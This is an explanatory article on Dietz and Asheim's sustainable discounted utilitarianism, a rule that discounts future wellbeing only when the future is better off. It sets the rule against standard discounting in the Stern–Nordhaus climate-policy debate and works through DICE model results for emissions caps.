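# Dietz and Asheim's sustainable discounted utilitarianism in climate policy

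## Why do economists disagree about discounting in climate policy?

In economics, discounting is the practice of giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. It matters a great deal in climate policy because a government that cuts greenhouse gas emissions pays at once, through more expensive energy and new equipment, while most of the damage it prevents would have affected people living decades or centuries later. To compare the two, economists have to estimate the present value of harm avoided in, say, 2125, and small differences in the discount rate change that value enormously. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that a rate of 2% a year gives a benefit a century away more than 54 times the value that a rate of 6% gives it.

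In *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism* (2012), Simon Dietz of the London School of Economics and Geir Asheim of the University of Oslo proposed a way to address the long dispute over the discount rate. Their rule, sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU), discounts future wellbeing only when the future is better off than the present.

### Discounting wellbeing and discounting money

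The standard approach starts from consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, and from utility, a number that stands for the wellbeing they get from it. Discounted utilitarianism (DU) ranks policies by the sum of each period's utility, with later utility multiplied by a constant factor below one for each period of delay. If U(c₀) is the utility of this year's consumption, U(c₁) that of next year's and so on, the total is

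U(c₀) + δU(c₁) + δ²U(c₂) + …

The discount factor δ equals 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the utility discount rate. This is the yearly rate at which DU reduces the weight of future utility only because it comes later. With ρ at 2%, the wellbeing of people a century from now counts for about 14% as much as the same wellbeing today. With ρ at 0.1%, it counts for about 90% as much. Setting ρ to zero turns DU into undiscounted utilitarianism, which ranks policies by the sum of utilities.

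A second reason to discount applies to money rather than wellbeing. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists use η, called inequality aversion, to measure how quickly the dollar's value falls as consumption rises. In most climate models, η also measures aversion to risk. When η is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much utility from the extra dollar; when η is 2, they get a quarter as much.

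Now suppose that consumption per person grows at a rate g. After t years people consume e^(gt) times as much as today, so an extra dollar brings them only e^(−ηgt) times as much utility. DU then marks that utility down by a further e^(−ρt). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), so the discount rate on consumption is

r = ρ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928.

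If η = 2 and growth is 1.5% a year, the growth term ηg is 3%. With ρ at 2%, r is 5%, and avoiding $1 million of climate damage 100 years from now is worth about $6,700 today. With ρ at 0.1%, r is 3.1% and the value is about $45,000. The change in ρ alone makes the value nearly seven times higher. Even $45,000 is less than a twentieth of the damage, because the growth term still adds 3 percentage points to r when ρ is close to zero.

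People often confuse ρ with r. Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, complained that a New York Times article implied that a near-zero ρ meant a near-zero discount rate on cash flows. The terminology adds to the confusion, because some economists use "social discount rate" for ρ, while governments generally use it for r.

The growth term in the Ramsey rule becomes negative when consumption shrinks. If consumption falls by 1% a year and η is 2, the term is −2%, which exactly cancels a ρ of 2%. The $1 million of damage in 100 years is then worth $1 million today. If ρ were zero, it would be worth about $7.4 million, because it would fall on people much poorer than we are. DU takes account of their poverty but still discounts their wellbeing because they live later.

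### Impartiality and sacrifice

Ramsey himself thought that last step was wrong. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments "is ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". This objection rests on impartiality between people. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache, which is just as valuable in one year as in another if everything else about the sufferer is the same.

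The economist Tyler Cowen added a more formal argument. He considered a person who could live either in this century or in the next, and whose life would go slightly better in the next, with nobody else affected. Living in the next century seems plainly the better outcome, since one person gains and no one loses, but it can rank as worse when ρ is positive.

Defenders of impartiality accept one reason for a positive ρ, the possibility that later generations will never exist. If the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, humanity has roughly a 90% chance of surviving a century, and it is reasonable to weight the wellbeing of people living a century from now by that probability. This justifies only a very small ρ, unless extinction is much more likely.

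On the other side, James Mirrlees, John Rawls, Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta objected that undiscounted utilitarianism, or DU with a near-zero ρ, may require heavy sacrifices from people today. A dollar invested today can yield more than a dollar later and go on benefiting one generation after another. If every later gain counts in full, the sum of utilities keeps rising as people today consume less, until they are so poor that the loss from giving up another dollar outweighs all the later gains from investing it. Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a ρ of zero would require people to save more than two thirds of their income.

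Dietz and Asheim trace the problem to the weight given to the present. If infinitely many generations count equally, each generation's share of the total weight is zero, even if it is the poorest.

Greaves observes that in a growing economy, utilitarianism requires people to give to descendants who will be richer than they are anyway. This is a more troubling objection than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism demands too much of the rich, because within one generation it requires the rich to give to the poor.

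One reply is to raise η and leave ρ at zero. A higher η reduces the value of gains to rich descendants, and so lowers the amount that the present generation has to save for them. Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz took this approach in 2003. Arrow instead held that people may favour their own generation somewhat, much as they may favour their own children. Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit replied that permission to favour one's own does not make anyone else's wellbeing less valuable. That seems right about value, but it makes policy harder, because a ranking of outcomes by total wellbeing then no longer settles how much a government should ask of its citizens.

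Another argument for discounting is technical. If the future has no end, an undiscounted sum of utilities may have no finite value, and then it cannot rank policies. Dasgupta responded that any positive ρ, however small, solves this problem, so the argument does not support a rate of 1% or 2%.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the DICE model

To get from a discount rate to a climate policy, economists also need a forecast of how emissions will affect consumption. Integrated assessment models produce this forecast by linking economic growth, emissions, warming and the economic damage from warming. The Yale economist William Nordhaus developed one such model, DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), in the early 1990s.

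Dietz and Asheim (2011) describe how DICE works in *Climate Policy under Sustainable Discounted Utilitarianism*, an earlier version of their paper. The model treats the world as a single economy and moves forward in ten-year steps. In each step, capital and labour produce output, and productivity usually rises over time. Production emits carbon dioxide, though less per unit of output as time passes. A simple climate module calculates how much of the gas stays in the atmosphere and how far temperatures rise. A "damage function" then converts this warming into a lost share of output, which leaves less to consume and invest. Cutting emissions reduces this later loss but uses up output now. An economist can enter a schedule of emissions cuts and see the resulting consumption over time, or have the model search for the schedule with the highest welfare.

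Growth dominates the results. In standard DICE with climate damage switched off, consumption per person rises from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105 and to more than $80,000 in 2205.

The dispute over discounting intensified in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern accepted the case for impartiality and set ρ at 0.1%, to allow for the risk of extinction. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, r was 1.4%, whereas most other analyses of climate change had used 4% to 6%. Stern's team estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world output every year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20% or more. They called for deep cuts in emissions at once. Nordhaus and most other modellers favoured a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and much steeper ones as societies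 grow richer.

In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) used DICE to find out how much of the disagreement came from discounting. He ran the model three times and compared the optimal carbon price, the charge on emissions at which the cost of cutting a little more equals the damage avoided.

| Run | ρ | η | Optimal carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
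| Standard DICE | 3%, falling to about 1% over 300 years | 1 | $17.12 |
| Stern's ρ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's ρ with a higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |

Changing ρ alone raised the price more than ninefold. It also brought the cuts forward. The standard run reduces emissions by 14% in 2050, while the run with Stern's ρ reduces them by 50% in 2015. The change in ρ explains most of the gap between the two prices, but Stern's own price, $311, was still twice as high, and Nordhaus could not identify why because Stern's team had used a different model.

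The third run is perhaps the most instructive, because it keeps Stern's near-zero ρ and still gives almost the same result as standard DICE. In a world that is growing steadily richer, a high η has much the same effect as a high ρ, so resolving the ethical argument about ρ alone is not enough to determine how much to spend on emissions cuts.

Nordhaus chose 2.25 on empirical rather than ethical grounds. He holds that economists can observe r in the returns on capital, and that any choice of ρ and η has to fit it. For instance, if capital returns 5% and consumption grows at 2%, then ρ must be 3% if η is 1, and η must be 2.5 if ρ is zero. By this test, Stern's values for ρ and η imply too low a return on capital and too much saving.

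Critics such as the philosopher John Broome answer that the discount rate for public policy depends on what society ought to do, which market returns cannot settle. Those returns partly reflect how people trade off consumption within their own lives, which is weak evidence of what they owe to others. The people who will live with climate change also have not been born yet, so they cannot lend or borrow in today's markets.

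Nordhaus's side is right that if other investments return 5%, future people would gain more from those than from a climate project that returns 2%. But Greaves explains that this only shows that a better investment exists. The climate project may still be better than consuming the money now, which is the comparison the Ramsey rule makes.

Nordhaus also pressed the ethical objection with an example in which scientists find a wrinkle in the climate system that would reduce output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, by the Stern team's method, it would be worth giving up 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it, a result he thought absurd. Consumption per person would rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200 on the review's own growth assumptions, or to $81,000 if climate damage was high. Nordhaus wrote that cutting consumption now to spare such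 wealthy descendants a loss "hardly seems ethically compelling".

Governments have recently moved their discount rates in opposite directions. The British Treasury cut its headline rate on consumption from 3.5% to 3% in 2026 (University of York, 2026). In 2025 the United States replaced a uniform 2% rate with its 2003 guidance of 3% for consumption and 7% for investment. The environmental data group EDGI criticised the US change in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

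### The case of a poorer future

Much of the ethical objection rests on Nordhaus's comparison of $7,600 with $81,000, which holds only if growth outpaces climate damage. If damage were bad enough to leave later generations poorer than people today, a sacrifice now would benefit people worse off than those making it. Dietz and Asheim argue that such a sacrifice, if it raises future wellbeing uniformly, should appeal to both utilitarians and egalitarians because it increases the sum of utilities and reduces inequality. When the future is richer, those two aims conflict, and it is reasonable for people today to weigh their own losses against their descendants' gains.

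In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the independent study behind the British change, Freeman and Groom (2026) advised the Treasury to use a rate of only 1.5% for projects whose benefits are greatest when society is in severe decline, such as preparation for pandemics. They reasoned that investment on behalf of a much poorer society is especially valuable, so even a low probability of such a future makes a real difference to the estimate.

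Freeman and Groom made this adjustment within the standard framework and kept a ρ of 0.5%, whereas Dietz and Asheim wanted to change the framework. In their view, DU sacrifices future generations too readily because it discounts their wellbeing even when they are poorer. They also think undiscounted utilitarianism requires too much sacrifice from the present generation, because it sets no limit on what people today must give up for richer descendants. They looked for a rule that would keep ordinary discounting, and its limit on sacrifice, as long as future generations are better off, but give those generations priority whenever they are not.

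## How does sustainable discounted utilitarianism weigh the present against the future?

Dietz and Asheim took their rule from the theory of economic growth. Asheim had developed it with Tapan Mitra, an economist at Cornell University, as a small change to DU. Asheim and Mitra (2009), in *Sustainability and Discounted Utilitarianism in Models of Economic Growth*, compare the utility of the present period, U(now), with the welfare of all the periods after it, W(later). Welfare from today on is

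(1 − δ)·U(now) + δ·W(later), if U(now) ≤ W(later)

W(later), if U(now) > W(later)

The top line is ordinary discounted utilitarianism. The bottom line applies when the present is better off than the future, and it omits U(now). Equivalently, welfare is the lower of the two expressions.

### The backward calculation

The rule compares one period with a whole stream, and the factor 1 − δ puts the two on the same scale. Suppose δ is 0.8, roughly the weight that a ρ of 2.3% a year produces over one of DICE's ten-year steps. A constant utility of 10 then has a plain discounted sum of 50, which can't be meaningfully compared with 10. Multiplying the sum by 0.2 brings it back to 10. The weights on successive periods are then 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. They add up to one, so welfare is a weighted average of utilities.

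Since W(later) itself depends on periods later still, the calculation has to start at the far end. Dietz and Asheim assume that consumption stays constant after 2395, when their model stops, and the welfare of a constant stream is simply its utility level. From there they work back one period at a time. Here is the calculation for utilities of 10, 9 and 15, followed by 12 forever, with δ = 0.8:

| Period | Utility | Welfare of later periods | Welfare from this period on |
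|---|---|---|---|
| 4 onwards | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.4 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 11.4 = 11.12 |

Period 3 gets no weight because it is better off than everything after it. Period 1 gets weight, even though period 2 is poorer, because the test compares period 1 with the welfare of all later periods (11.4), not just the next one. The weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0 and, for period 4 onwards, 0.64, which add up to one. DU would give the same stream a welfare of 11.50.

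If utility never falls over time, SDU and DU give the same answer. In every period, later utilities are at least as high as the present one, so their weighted average is too, and the top line of the SDU rule applies.

### Sacrifices for a poorer or a richer future

Suppose that present utility is 10 and utility in every later period is 8, or (10, 8, 8, …). A policy would lower present utility by 1 and raise utility in every later period by 0.1, giving (9, 8.1, 8.1, …). With δ = 0.8, the policy lowers DU welfare from 8.40 to 8.28. But it raises SDU welfare from 8 to 8.1, because the present is better off than the future both with and without the policy.

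Now suppose the future is richer, and the same policy turns (10, 12, 12, …) into (9, 12.1, 12.1, …). Both rules rank the policy as worse, because it lowers welfare from 11.60 to 11.48.

Unlike undiscounted utilitarianism, SDU limits what the present must give up for a poorer future. Under DU, a permanent gain of 0.1 justifies a present sacrifice of up to 0.4, whether the future is richer or poorer. In the case of the poorer future, it justifies a sacrifice of up to 2.4 under SDU. Most of that sacrifice, the fall from 10 to 8.1, does not count against the policy. Below 8.1 the present is poorer than the future, so its further losses count, and the policy stops being worthwhile once present utility reaches 7.6.

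### The axioms behind the rule

Economists often defend a rule like this by showing that it follows from axioms, which are general conditions that seem reasonable in themselves. The central axiom for SDU is Hammond Equity for the Future, adapted from an equity condition that the economist Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. It applies to streams in which all later generations are equally well off. If the present generation makes a sacrifice, all later generations gain equally, and the present generation is still better off than they are, then the new stream cannot be worse than the old one. The move from (10, 8, 8, …) to (9, 8.1, 8.1, …) meets these conditions, so DU violates the axiom when it counts the move as a loss.

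Egalitarians and utilitarians can both accept the axiom. In this example, the gap between present and future shrinks from 2 to 0.9, and total utility is higher once eleven later generations are counted. Hammond's original condition is harder for utilitarians to accept because it gives priority to a poor generation over a single richer one, even if the poor generation gains very little and the richer one loses a great deal. The version for the future weighs one generation's loss against gains for infinitely many. Asheim and Mitra point out that, under certain consistency requirements, this version follows even from the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from richer to poorer generations.

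Asheim (2008), in *Sustainable intergenerational preferences*, lists five other axioms that he, Mitra and the economist Bertil Tungodden combined with it:

- Order: the rule can compare any two streams, and its comparisons are consistent with one another.
- Monotonicity: extra wellbeing for some generation never makes a stream worse.
- Restricted Dominance: a constant stream becomes worse if the present falls below the constant level, so (8, 9, 9, …) ranks below (9, 9, 9, …).
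- Independent Future: if the present is equally well off in two streams, the ranking depends only on what comes later.
- Restricted Continuity: as a stream comes closer and closer to one with a constant future, its ranking does not suddenly jump.

SDU satisfies all six axioms, but so do many other rules that count the present only when it is worse off than the future. The axioms determine when the present counts but not how much. Asheim and Mitra chose a weighted average with a fixed δ because it makes SDU easy to work with and to compare with DU.

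DU has an axiomatic defence of its own, which Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960. One of his conditions, now known as Independent Present, concerns streams that differ only in the first two periods. Their ranking must not depend on what happens from the third period on. Consider two choices:

- (1, 4, 5, 5, …) or (2, 2, 5, 5, …)
- (1, 4, 2, 2, …) or (2, 2, 2, 2, …)

In both pairs, the first generation can give up 1 so that the second gains 2, so Independent Present requires the same choice in each. With δ = 0.6, DU ranks the sacrifice higher in both, by 3.16 to 3.08 in the upper pair and 2.08 to 2 in the lower. SDU also ranks it higher in the upper pair, where no stream ever falls. In the lower pair, SDU gives the sacrifice a welfare of only 1.6, against 2 for equality. The second generation's 4 gets no weight there because it is more than any later generation will have.

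The argument for Independent Present is that later generations are equally well off whichever stream society chooses, so it is hard to see why they should affect a trade between the first two. But their wellbeing determines whether the poorest generation is helping the second poorest, as in the upper pair, or making a sacrifice for the richest, as in the lower pair. Someone who cares about relative position will treat the two cases differently, while a strict utilitarian will not. No rule can satisfy both Independent Present and Hammond Equity for the Future if it also meets the continuity, monotonicity and Independent Future conditions and gives the present any weight. SDU keeps Independent Present only for streams in which wellbeing never falls.

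### Gains that count for nothing

If present utility in the stream (10, 8, 8, …) rises from 10 to 11 and later utilities stay the same, SDU welfare remains 8. This violates strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses. The effect can extend over many generations. If utility is 10 for ten periods and then 3 forever, SDU welfare is 3, the same as if utility had been 3 from the start. DU welfare with δ = 0.8 is about 9.25.

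This insensitivity follows from Hammond Equity for the Future if the rule is continuous. Suppose the stream (10, 8, 8, …) is replaced by (8.02, 8.01, 8.01, …). The present gives up 1.98 and each later generation gains 0.01, but the present is still slightly better off than later generations. The axiom therefore implies that the first stream is not better than the second. The same holds if the second stream is (8.002, 8.001, 8.001, …), or one even closer to a constant 8. Continuity then implies that (10, 8, 8, …) is not better than (8, 8, 8, …). Strong Pareto implies that it is better, so a continuous rule cannot satisfy both axioms.

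A critic could give up continuity instead, as undiscounted utilitarianism and leximin do. Leximin compares streams by their worst-off generations and, if those tie, by their next worst-off. Both approaches satisfy strong Pareto and Hammond Equity for the Future, but neither can express welfare as a single number, which makes them awkward for policy analysis. Asheim (2010), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes a more general dilemma in which no explicitly defined ranking can treat all generations equally, respond to the interests of each one, and compare every pair of infinite streams.

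The free gain from 10 to 11 is fairly easy to deal with. If we ranked streams by SDU and used DU only to break ties, that gain would count and every strict SDU ranking would stay the same, but we would lose continuity and the single welfare number. Even with the tie-break, the present would still have to give up 1.98 so that each later, poorer generation could gain 0.01. Anyone who finds that excessive is objecting to Hammond Equity for the Future itself. The utilitarian case for the axiom also relies on a very long future, since it would take 198 later generations to make up the loss.

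### Population growth and risk

Asheim and Mitra assumed a constant population and a future known in advance. Neither assumption holds in climate policy, so Dietz and Asheim extended the rule.

For population they followed classical utilitarianism, which multiplies the utility of the average person by the number of people. If N is the population in each period and β is the discount factor before any adjustment for population, the weight on the present is

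1 − δ = N(now) / [N(now) + β·N(next period) + β²·N(the period after) + …]

With β = 0.8 and a constant population, the weight on the present is 0.2. If the population grows by 10% per period, this weight falls to 0.12 and δ rises to 0.88. Population growth thus gives the future more weight, but it does not make the future rank as better off, because the comparison that determines whether the present counts still uses utility per person.

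Under risk, welfare under SDU can depend on whether an economist averages the possible outcomes before or after valuing them. Suppose utility is 10 now and later will be either 20, with a probability of 90%, or 5, with a probability of 10%, and δ = 0.8. If the economist averages first, expected utility later is 18.5. This is higher than present utility, so SDU gives the same welfare as DU, 16.8. If the economist values each outcome first, the good outcome gives welfare of 18. In the bad outcome, the present is better off than the future, so welfare is 5. The probability-weighted average is then 16.7.

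The order changes welfare only slightly, but it has a larger effect on the value of a sacrifice. Suppose people today can give up 1 to improve only the bad outcome. Under DU, or under SDU with averaging first, the sacrifice lowers welfare by 0.2 and each unit of improvement raises it by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the bad outcome has to improve by more than 2.5 to justify the sacrifice. If SDU is applied to each outcome first, the sacrifice counts only in the good outcome and lowers welfare by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Each unit of improvement then raises welfare by the full 0.1, so the threshold falls to 1.8. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the thresholds would be 0.5 under DU and 0.2 under SDU applied to each outcome first.

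Dietz and Asheim valued each outcome before averaging across outcomes. Their main reason was that different people will be born in different futures. Those who would live through severe climate change are not the people who would live in a world that avoided it, so no individual faces a gamble between the two for which we could calculate an expected utility. They left the question of which order has the better axiomatic basis to later research. The order matters a good deal because, in a model where consumption grows strongly on average, averaging first would leave little room for SDU to differ from DU.

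Valuing each outcome first also has a drawback, because the ranking of two policies can change merely because time passes. In Dietz and Asheim's example, policy A gives a utility of 1 forever. Policy B gives 1 for three periods, then either 5 forever or 0 forever, with equal probability. With δ = 0.5, B's good outcome is worth 1.5 today and its bad outcome 0. These average 0.75, so A, worth 1, ranks higher. Two periods later, B's good outcome is worth 3 and its average is 1.5, so B ranks higher, although nobody has learned anything new. Under DU, B ranks higher at both dates.

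The reversal happens because utility before a collapse gets no weight, and less of that utility lies ahead as the collapse comes closer. Counting the utility of earlier generations could restore consistency, but then the right policy today would depend on how well off those generations had been.

### Rival criteria in growth models

Without risk, SDU is time-consistent, which gives it an advantage over several similar criteria. Asheim (2016), in *Sustainable growth*, compared it with three of them, as well as with DU and undiscounted utilitarianism:

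- Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Asheim developed with Stéphane Zuber, sorts generations from poorest to richest and discounts by position in that order instead of by time.
- The Calvo criterion calculates DU welfare from the standpoint of each generation in turn and ranks streams by the lowest result.
- The Chichilnisky criterion adds to DU a separate term for utility in the infinitely distant future.

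Two axioms in Chichilnisky (2013), *Sustainable Development*, require that neither the present nor the future play a dictatorial role in society's choices. Discounted utilitarianism (DU) fails the condition on the present, because what happens after some finite date cannot change its ranking of two streams. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU) meets both conditions, but not Chichilnisky's further requirement of strong Pareto.

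Asheim first adjusted the criteria so that they all chose the same growth path in one simple economy. He then changed the economy and applied four tests: whether each criterion selected a single stream that later generations would have no reason to revise, wasted nothing, adjusted growth to circumstances, and left later generations no worse off than the present. He used three models, one with a constant return on capital, a Ramsey-style one where the return falls as capital accumulates, and one where production also needs an exhaustible natural resource.

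| Criterion | Time-consistent | Result in the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted utilitarianism | Yes | May find no best stream in the Ramsey and resource models |
| DU | Yes | Leaves later generations poorer if the return on capital is low, and always in the resource model |
| SDU | Yes | Passes all four tests |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | No | Passes all four tests |
| Calvo | No | Passes all four tests |
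| Chichilnisky | No | Finds no best stream in the Ramsey and resource models |

The difference between DU and SDU is clearest in the resource model. As the resource runs down, the return on capital falls towards zero, so it eventually drops below any positive ρ, however small. DU then favours consuming earlier at the expense of later generations, and consumption shrinks towards zero, even though the economy could have maintained a constant positive level forever. Under SDU, consumption grows while capital is productive enough and then stays level. Maximin, which gives weight only to the worst-off generation, would also protect the distant future, but Asheim objects that it would keep a poor economy poor because it allows no sacrifice for the sake of growth.

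The Chichilnisky criterion fails because there is never a best time to switch from the DU path to a sustainable one. Delaying the switch by one more period always improves the score, but following the DU path forever does not. Rank-discounted utilitarianism and the Calvo criterion pass the tests even though, unlike SDU, they are not time-consistent in general. Under rank-discounted utilitarianism, for instance, a generation's weight depends on its rank among those still to come, and that rank can change as generations pass.

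Rank-discounted utilitarianism and SDU choose the same streams in all three models, but only the rank-based rule treats generations equally. With δ = 0.6, the rank-based rule assigns a welfare of 3.16 to both (1, 4, 5, 5, …) and (4, 1, 5, 5, …), while SDU assigns 3.16 to the first and 3.4 to the second. Ramsey's objection to discounting by date therefore still applies to SDU, but it is weaker because SDU never discounts a future that is poorer than the present.

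SDU succeeds in these tests partly because Asheim and Mitra designed it to protect later generations from being worse off. The models also leave out risk, population growth and inequality within a generation, and they hold technology constant. Asheim and Mitra note that when technology changes, the best stream under SDU can include a fall in consumption.

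## How much emissions reduction does the rule support?

In standard DICE, growth makes each generation richer than the last, so SDU and DU rank climate policies the same way. To find out whether the choice of rule matters in practice, Dietz and Asheim therefore allowed for the chance that growth fails. They ran the 2007 version of the model 1,000 times, each time with different values for eight uncertain parameters.

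Four of the eight parameters determine emissions: productivity growth, population, the speed at which production becomes less carbon-intensive, and the remaining stock of fossil fuels. A fifth sets the price of a "backstop" technology that could eliminate emissions. The other three determine how much carbon dioxide the oceans absorb, how much the planet warms, and how much damage the warming does. Six of the eight probability distributions came from Nordhaus. Productivity growth, for example, starts at 0.92% a year on average with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so productivity shrinks from the outset in about one run in a hundred. Dietz and Asheim replaced Nordhaus's distributions for warming and damage because they thought he had understated the risk of disaster.

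### Warming and damage

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nordhaus had used a bell curve centred on 3°C, which gives a 0.1% chance of 6.3°C or more. In several of the estimates that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) compiled in 2007, that chance is 5–10%. Dietz and Asheim chose a log-normal distribution, which also has a median of 3°C but has a long upper tail, giving a 3% chance of at least 6.3°C.

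In standard DICE, damage rises roughly with the square of warming. A rise of 5°C then costs only 6% of output, even though 5°C is about the difference between today's climate and the coldest point of the last ice age. Dietz and Asheim added a much steeper term, so that the share of output left after warming of T degrees is

1 / (1 + α₁T + α₂T² + (α₃T)⁷)

Their paper prints the last term as α₃T⁷, but with the mean α₃ of 0.082, that term would imply a loss of more than 99.9% of output at 5°C. The losses they report fit (α₃T)⁷ instead.

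| Value of α₃ | Output lost at 5°C | Warming that halves output |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero (standard DICE) | 6% | about 18°C |
| Mean | 7% | about 11°C |
| Three standard deviations above the mean | 25% | 6°C |

The last row is close to a function proposed by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that estimates of damage beyond about 3°C are largely guesswork. A value that high occurs in only about one in 700 runs, so most runs use fairly mild damage.

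### When consumption falls

SDU and DU can differ only in runs where consumption per person falls at some point, which is hard to produce in a growing economy. Without climate damage, consumption in standard DICE grows by about 12% per decade in the 22nd century. For consumption to fall, climate change would have to destroy roughly another tenth of output within ten years. If productivity grows slowly, less damage would be enough.

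Dietz and Asheim compared business as usual with capping atmospheric carbon dioxide at either 560 parts per million (ppm), twice the pre-industrial level, or 420 ppm, 1.5 times the pre-industrial level. Under all three policies, the chance that consumption falls stays below 9% in every decade up to 2205. This chance is almost the same under each policy for the first century, because emissions cuts can't prevent a fall in productivity and come too late to prevent some of the worst damage. In the 22nd century, the chance rises markedly under business as usual but stays roughly flat under the caps. In one run, the tighter cap was so expensive at first that consumption fell earlier than it otherwise would have.

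### The value of the two caps

To express the gains in understandable units, Dietz and Asheim used stationary equivalent consumption, the constant consumption level that has the same welfare as a given stream. They set ρ at 2% and η at 2, and assumed that people always save 22% of output. The gains over business as usual were:

| Cap | Rule | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
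| 560 ppm | SDU | −0.13% | 4.70% | 0.72% |
| 560 ppm | DU | −0.14% | 0.20% | 0.67% |
| 420 ppm | SDU | −1.69% | 3.83% | 0.51% |
| 420 ppm | DU | −1.70% | −0.67% | 0.41% |

On average, the looser cap is worth more than twenty times as much under SDU as under DU, and the tighter cap goes from a loss to a gain. But the percentiles hardly differ between the rules, which suggests that the rules agree in the great majority of runs. Under SDU, each cap's mean is higher than its 95th percentile, so fewer than 50 of the 1,000 runs account for most of the gain. For the looser cap to average 4.70%, the gain in the top 50 runs has to average at least 80%.

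An example shows how the gains can be so large. Suppose consumption is 10 until 2205 and then falls to 5 forever unless governments act. Under SDU, business as usual has a stationary equivalent of 5, because the better-off people before the fall get no weight. Preventing the fall raises the stationary equivalent to 10, a gain of 100%. Ignoring population growth, DU with ρ at 2% gives everything after 2205 about 2% of the total weight, so preventing the fall brings a gain of about 2%.

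The 4.70% figure is therefore fragile. Dietz and Asheim give no margin of error for it, and a fresh set of 1,000 runs could contain noticeably more or fewer disasters. The design may also make the disasters worse than they would be in reality. Business as usual follows a fixed schedule, so even in the worst runs governments don't cut emissions further as their citizens get poorer. People also cannot save more to prepare for hard times. Nordhaus found that fixing the savings rate makes almost no difference, but he tested this under DU with standard parameter values, where there is no collapse to prepare for.

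### Changing the utility discount rate

Dietz and Asheim repeated the comparison for values of ρ between 0 and 5%. When ρ is zero, the two rules are identical, and the gains are 32.9% for the looser cap and 95.0% for the tighter one. In that limit, all the weight falls on the constant consumption they assume after 2395, and none on the cost of the cuts. This is why the tighter cap does better than the looser one when ρ is zero but worse when ρ is 2%.

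The gains fall quickly as ρ rises. Under DU, both caps eventually do worse than business as usual, but under SDU both remain worthwhile even when ρ is 5%. Preventing the fall from 10 to 5 in the example is worth 100% under SDU at any positive ρ, but less than 0.01% under DU when ρ is 5%.

Dietz and Asheim consider it particularly significant that the difference between the rules remains large even at high values of ρ. In the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, the case for deep cuts seemed to depend on a near-zero ρ. SDU can support substantial cuts without one, but the case then depends on how likely disasters are, which is also hard to establish. Dietz and Asheim leave open what value of ρ to use with SDU.

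### Better than business as usual, or best?

Tightening the cap from 560 to 420 ppm reduces the mean gain over business as usual by 0.87 percentage points under both SDU and DU. Switching from DU to SDU adds 4.5 points to the value of either cap, so it gives no extra support to the tighter one. The likely reason is that the looser cap already prevents most of the disasters that emissions cuts can prevent, so tightening it mainly adds costs in ordinary runs, which both rules count in the same way.

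Dietz and Asheim also searched for the best schedule of emissions cuts under each rule, again with ρ at 2%, and this time let the savings rate vary too. The search takes far more computing power, so they used only 250 runs. About seven of those would have a climate sensitivity above 6.3°C, which is a small sample for a result that depends on extremes.

The best schedule under SDU cuts emissions at least as much as the one under DU in every period, and considerably more in the second half of this century and in the next. The difference is still modest compared with the twentyfold difference in value. In *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017) report that about 70% of emissions are eliminated in 2150 under DU and 65% under SDU, but they have probably swapped the two figures, since this contradicts Dietz and Asheim's description.

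Under both rules, optimal emissions keep rising for at least a century, though much more slowly than under business as usual. Dietz and Asheim attribute this to the 2% utility discount rate (ρ) and expect an earlier peak if ρ is closer to zero. At 2%, SDU makes a strong case for limiting emissions, but it does not support the rapid reductions that Stern called for. Justifying those reductions with SDU still requires a low ρ or a more pessimistic model.

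### What later evidence changes

Research since 2012 has made very high climate sensitivity look less likely. The IPCC's likely range narrowed from 2–4.5°C in 2007 to 2.5–4°C in 2021. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, lowered the estimate further by comparing satellite observations of clouds with eight climate models. Real clouds contain more ice than the simulated ones. As some of that ice turns to liquid in a warmer climate, clouds become thicker and reflect more sunlight, so models with too little ice exaggerate the warming. Their central estimate is 3.0°C, with a 5% chance of more than 4.5°C, compared with about 15% in the distribution Dietz and Asheim used in their runs.

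The change is larger for extreme values. A log-normal curve with Zhou and colleagues' median and 95th percentile gives only about a 0.1% chance of 6.3°C or more, or 1 run in 1,000 rather than 30 in 1,000. Eight models are too few to establish the shape of the tail, but on this evidence the value of emissions cuts under SDU should fall, and the gap between SDU and DU should narrow.

Estimates of damage from moderate warming have gone up. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, present DICE-2023, whose damage coefficient is almost twice that of the 2016 version. The new coefficient implies a loss of 3.1% of output at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C, compared with about 2.5% and 5.5% for Dietz and Asheim's average function. Higher damages make emissions cuts more valuable under both rules.

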